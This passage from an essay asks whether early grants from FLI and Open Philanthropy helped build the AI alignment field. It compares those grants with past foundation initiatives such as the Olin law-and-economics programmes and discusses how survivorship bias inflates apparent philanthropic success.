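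Alignment had some of the same features in 2014: a popular book, a small institute that published little in mainstream journals, and a premise that many computer scientists doubted. FLI and Open Philanthropy avoided a similar quarrel partly by funding scientists in neighbouring fields, such as Thomas Dietterich and Stuart Russell, who had no reason to exclude a field they were being paid to work in. The open letter also helped, because it had attracted leading AI researchers before the grants.

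### When did early money matter?

Early money seems to have had the most effect where few others would pay. Jacob and Lefgren estimated a small effect in a system with many funders, whereas Perutz had lost his only funder. In 2015, few others would pay for alignment research, but this was less true of reliability research, which public agencies also funded.

A field's low prestige also gave donors a chance to help it. The Olin Foundation paid for law and economics programmes at Chicago, Yale and Harvard, and other law schools then felt pressure to follow. Alignment had low prestige too, though its prestige had begun to rise before FLI awarded any grants. Russell's centre at Berkeley is the closest parallel to the Olin programmes, since it gave alignment a place at a university that others imitate.

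The clearest successes also created research jobs in fields that had hardly any. The Kennedy Institute employed scholars full-time, and 16 of the 33 economists who went to law school on Olin fellowships found academic jobs. Jobs in alignment were also scarce, but few of the FLI grants could pay for a new one. Open Philanthropy's five years of support for Berkeley was much more like the funding behind the earlier successes.

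The length of funding also mattered. The Rockefeller, Olin and Hartford foundations each supported their fields for more than a decade, whereas Myers found that the effects of a single grant faded within about five years. FLI's awards lasted three years at most and would probably have had a similarly temporary effect on their own, but Open Philanthropy continued to fund the subject after they ended.

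### The fields that nobody writes about

These histories almost certainly make philanthropy look more successful than it is. One of Muehlhauser's starting points was a casebook of "100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives". Historians also have little reason to write about a field that never grew, and such a field has few former students and no anniversary volumes. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology are unusual among failed fields because their ideas became famous.

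The bias toward writing about successes could be large. Suppose that donors try to start 20 fields and five succeed, a rate of 25%. If historians write about four of the successes and only one of the failures, a reader will see a success rate of 80%. Counting the Nobel Prize winners funded by the Rockefeller Foundation has the same flaw, because the count leaves out the many scientists it funded who discovered nothing remarkable.

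Selection can also exaggerate how much the money mattered in the successes. Donors prefer subjects that already show promise, and historians prefer to study those that later flourished, so many of the fields they write about would have grown anyway. The same selection applies to AI safety, because few people would ask whether the grants of 2015–17 created the field if it had disappeared by 2020.

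The NIH studies largely avoid this problem because they include unsuccessful applicants. A historian could do something similar by using several foundations' annual reports to list every field the foundations announced they would build, then following each for 30 years, including those the foundations never mentioned again.
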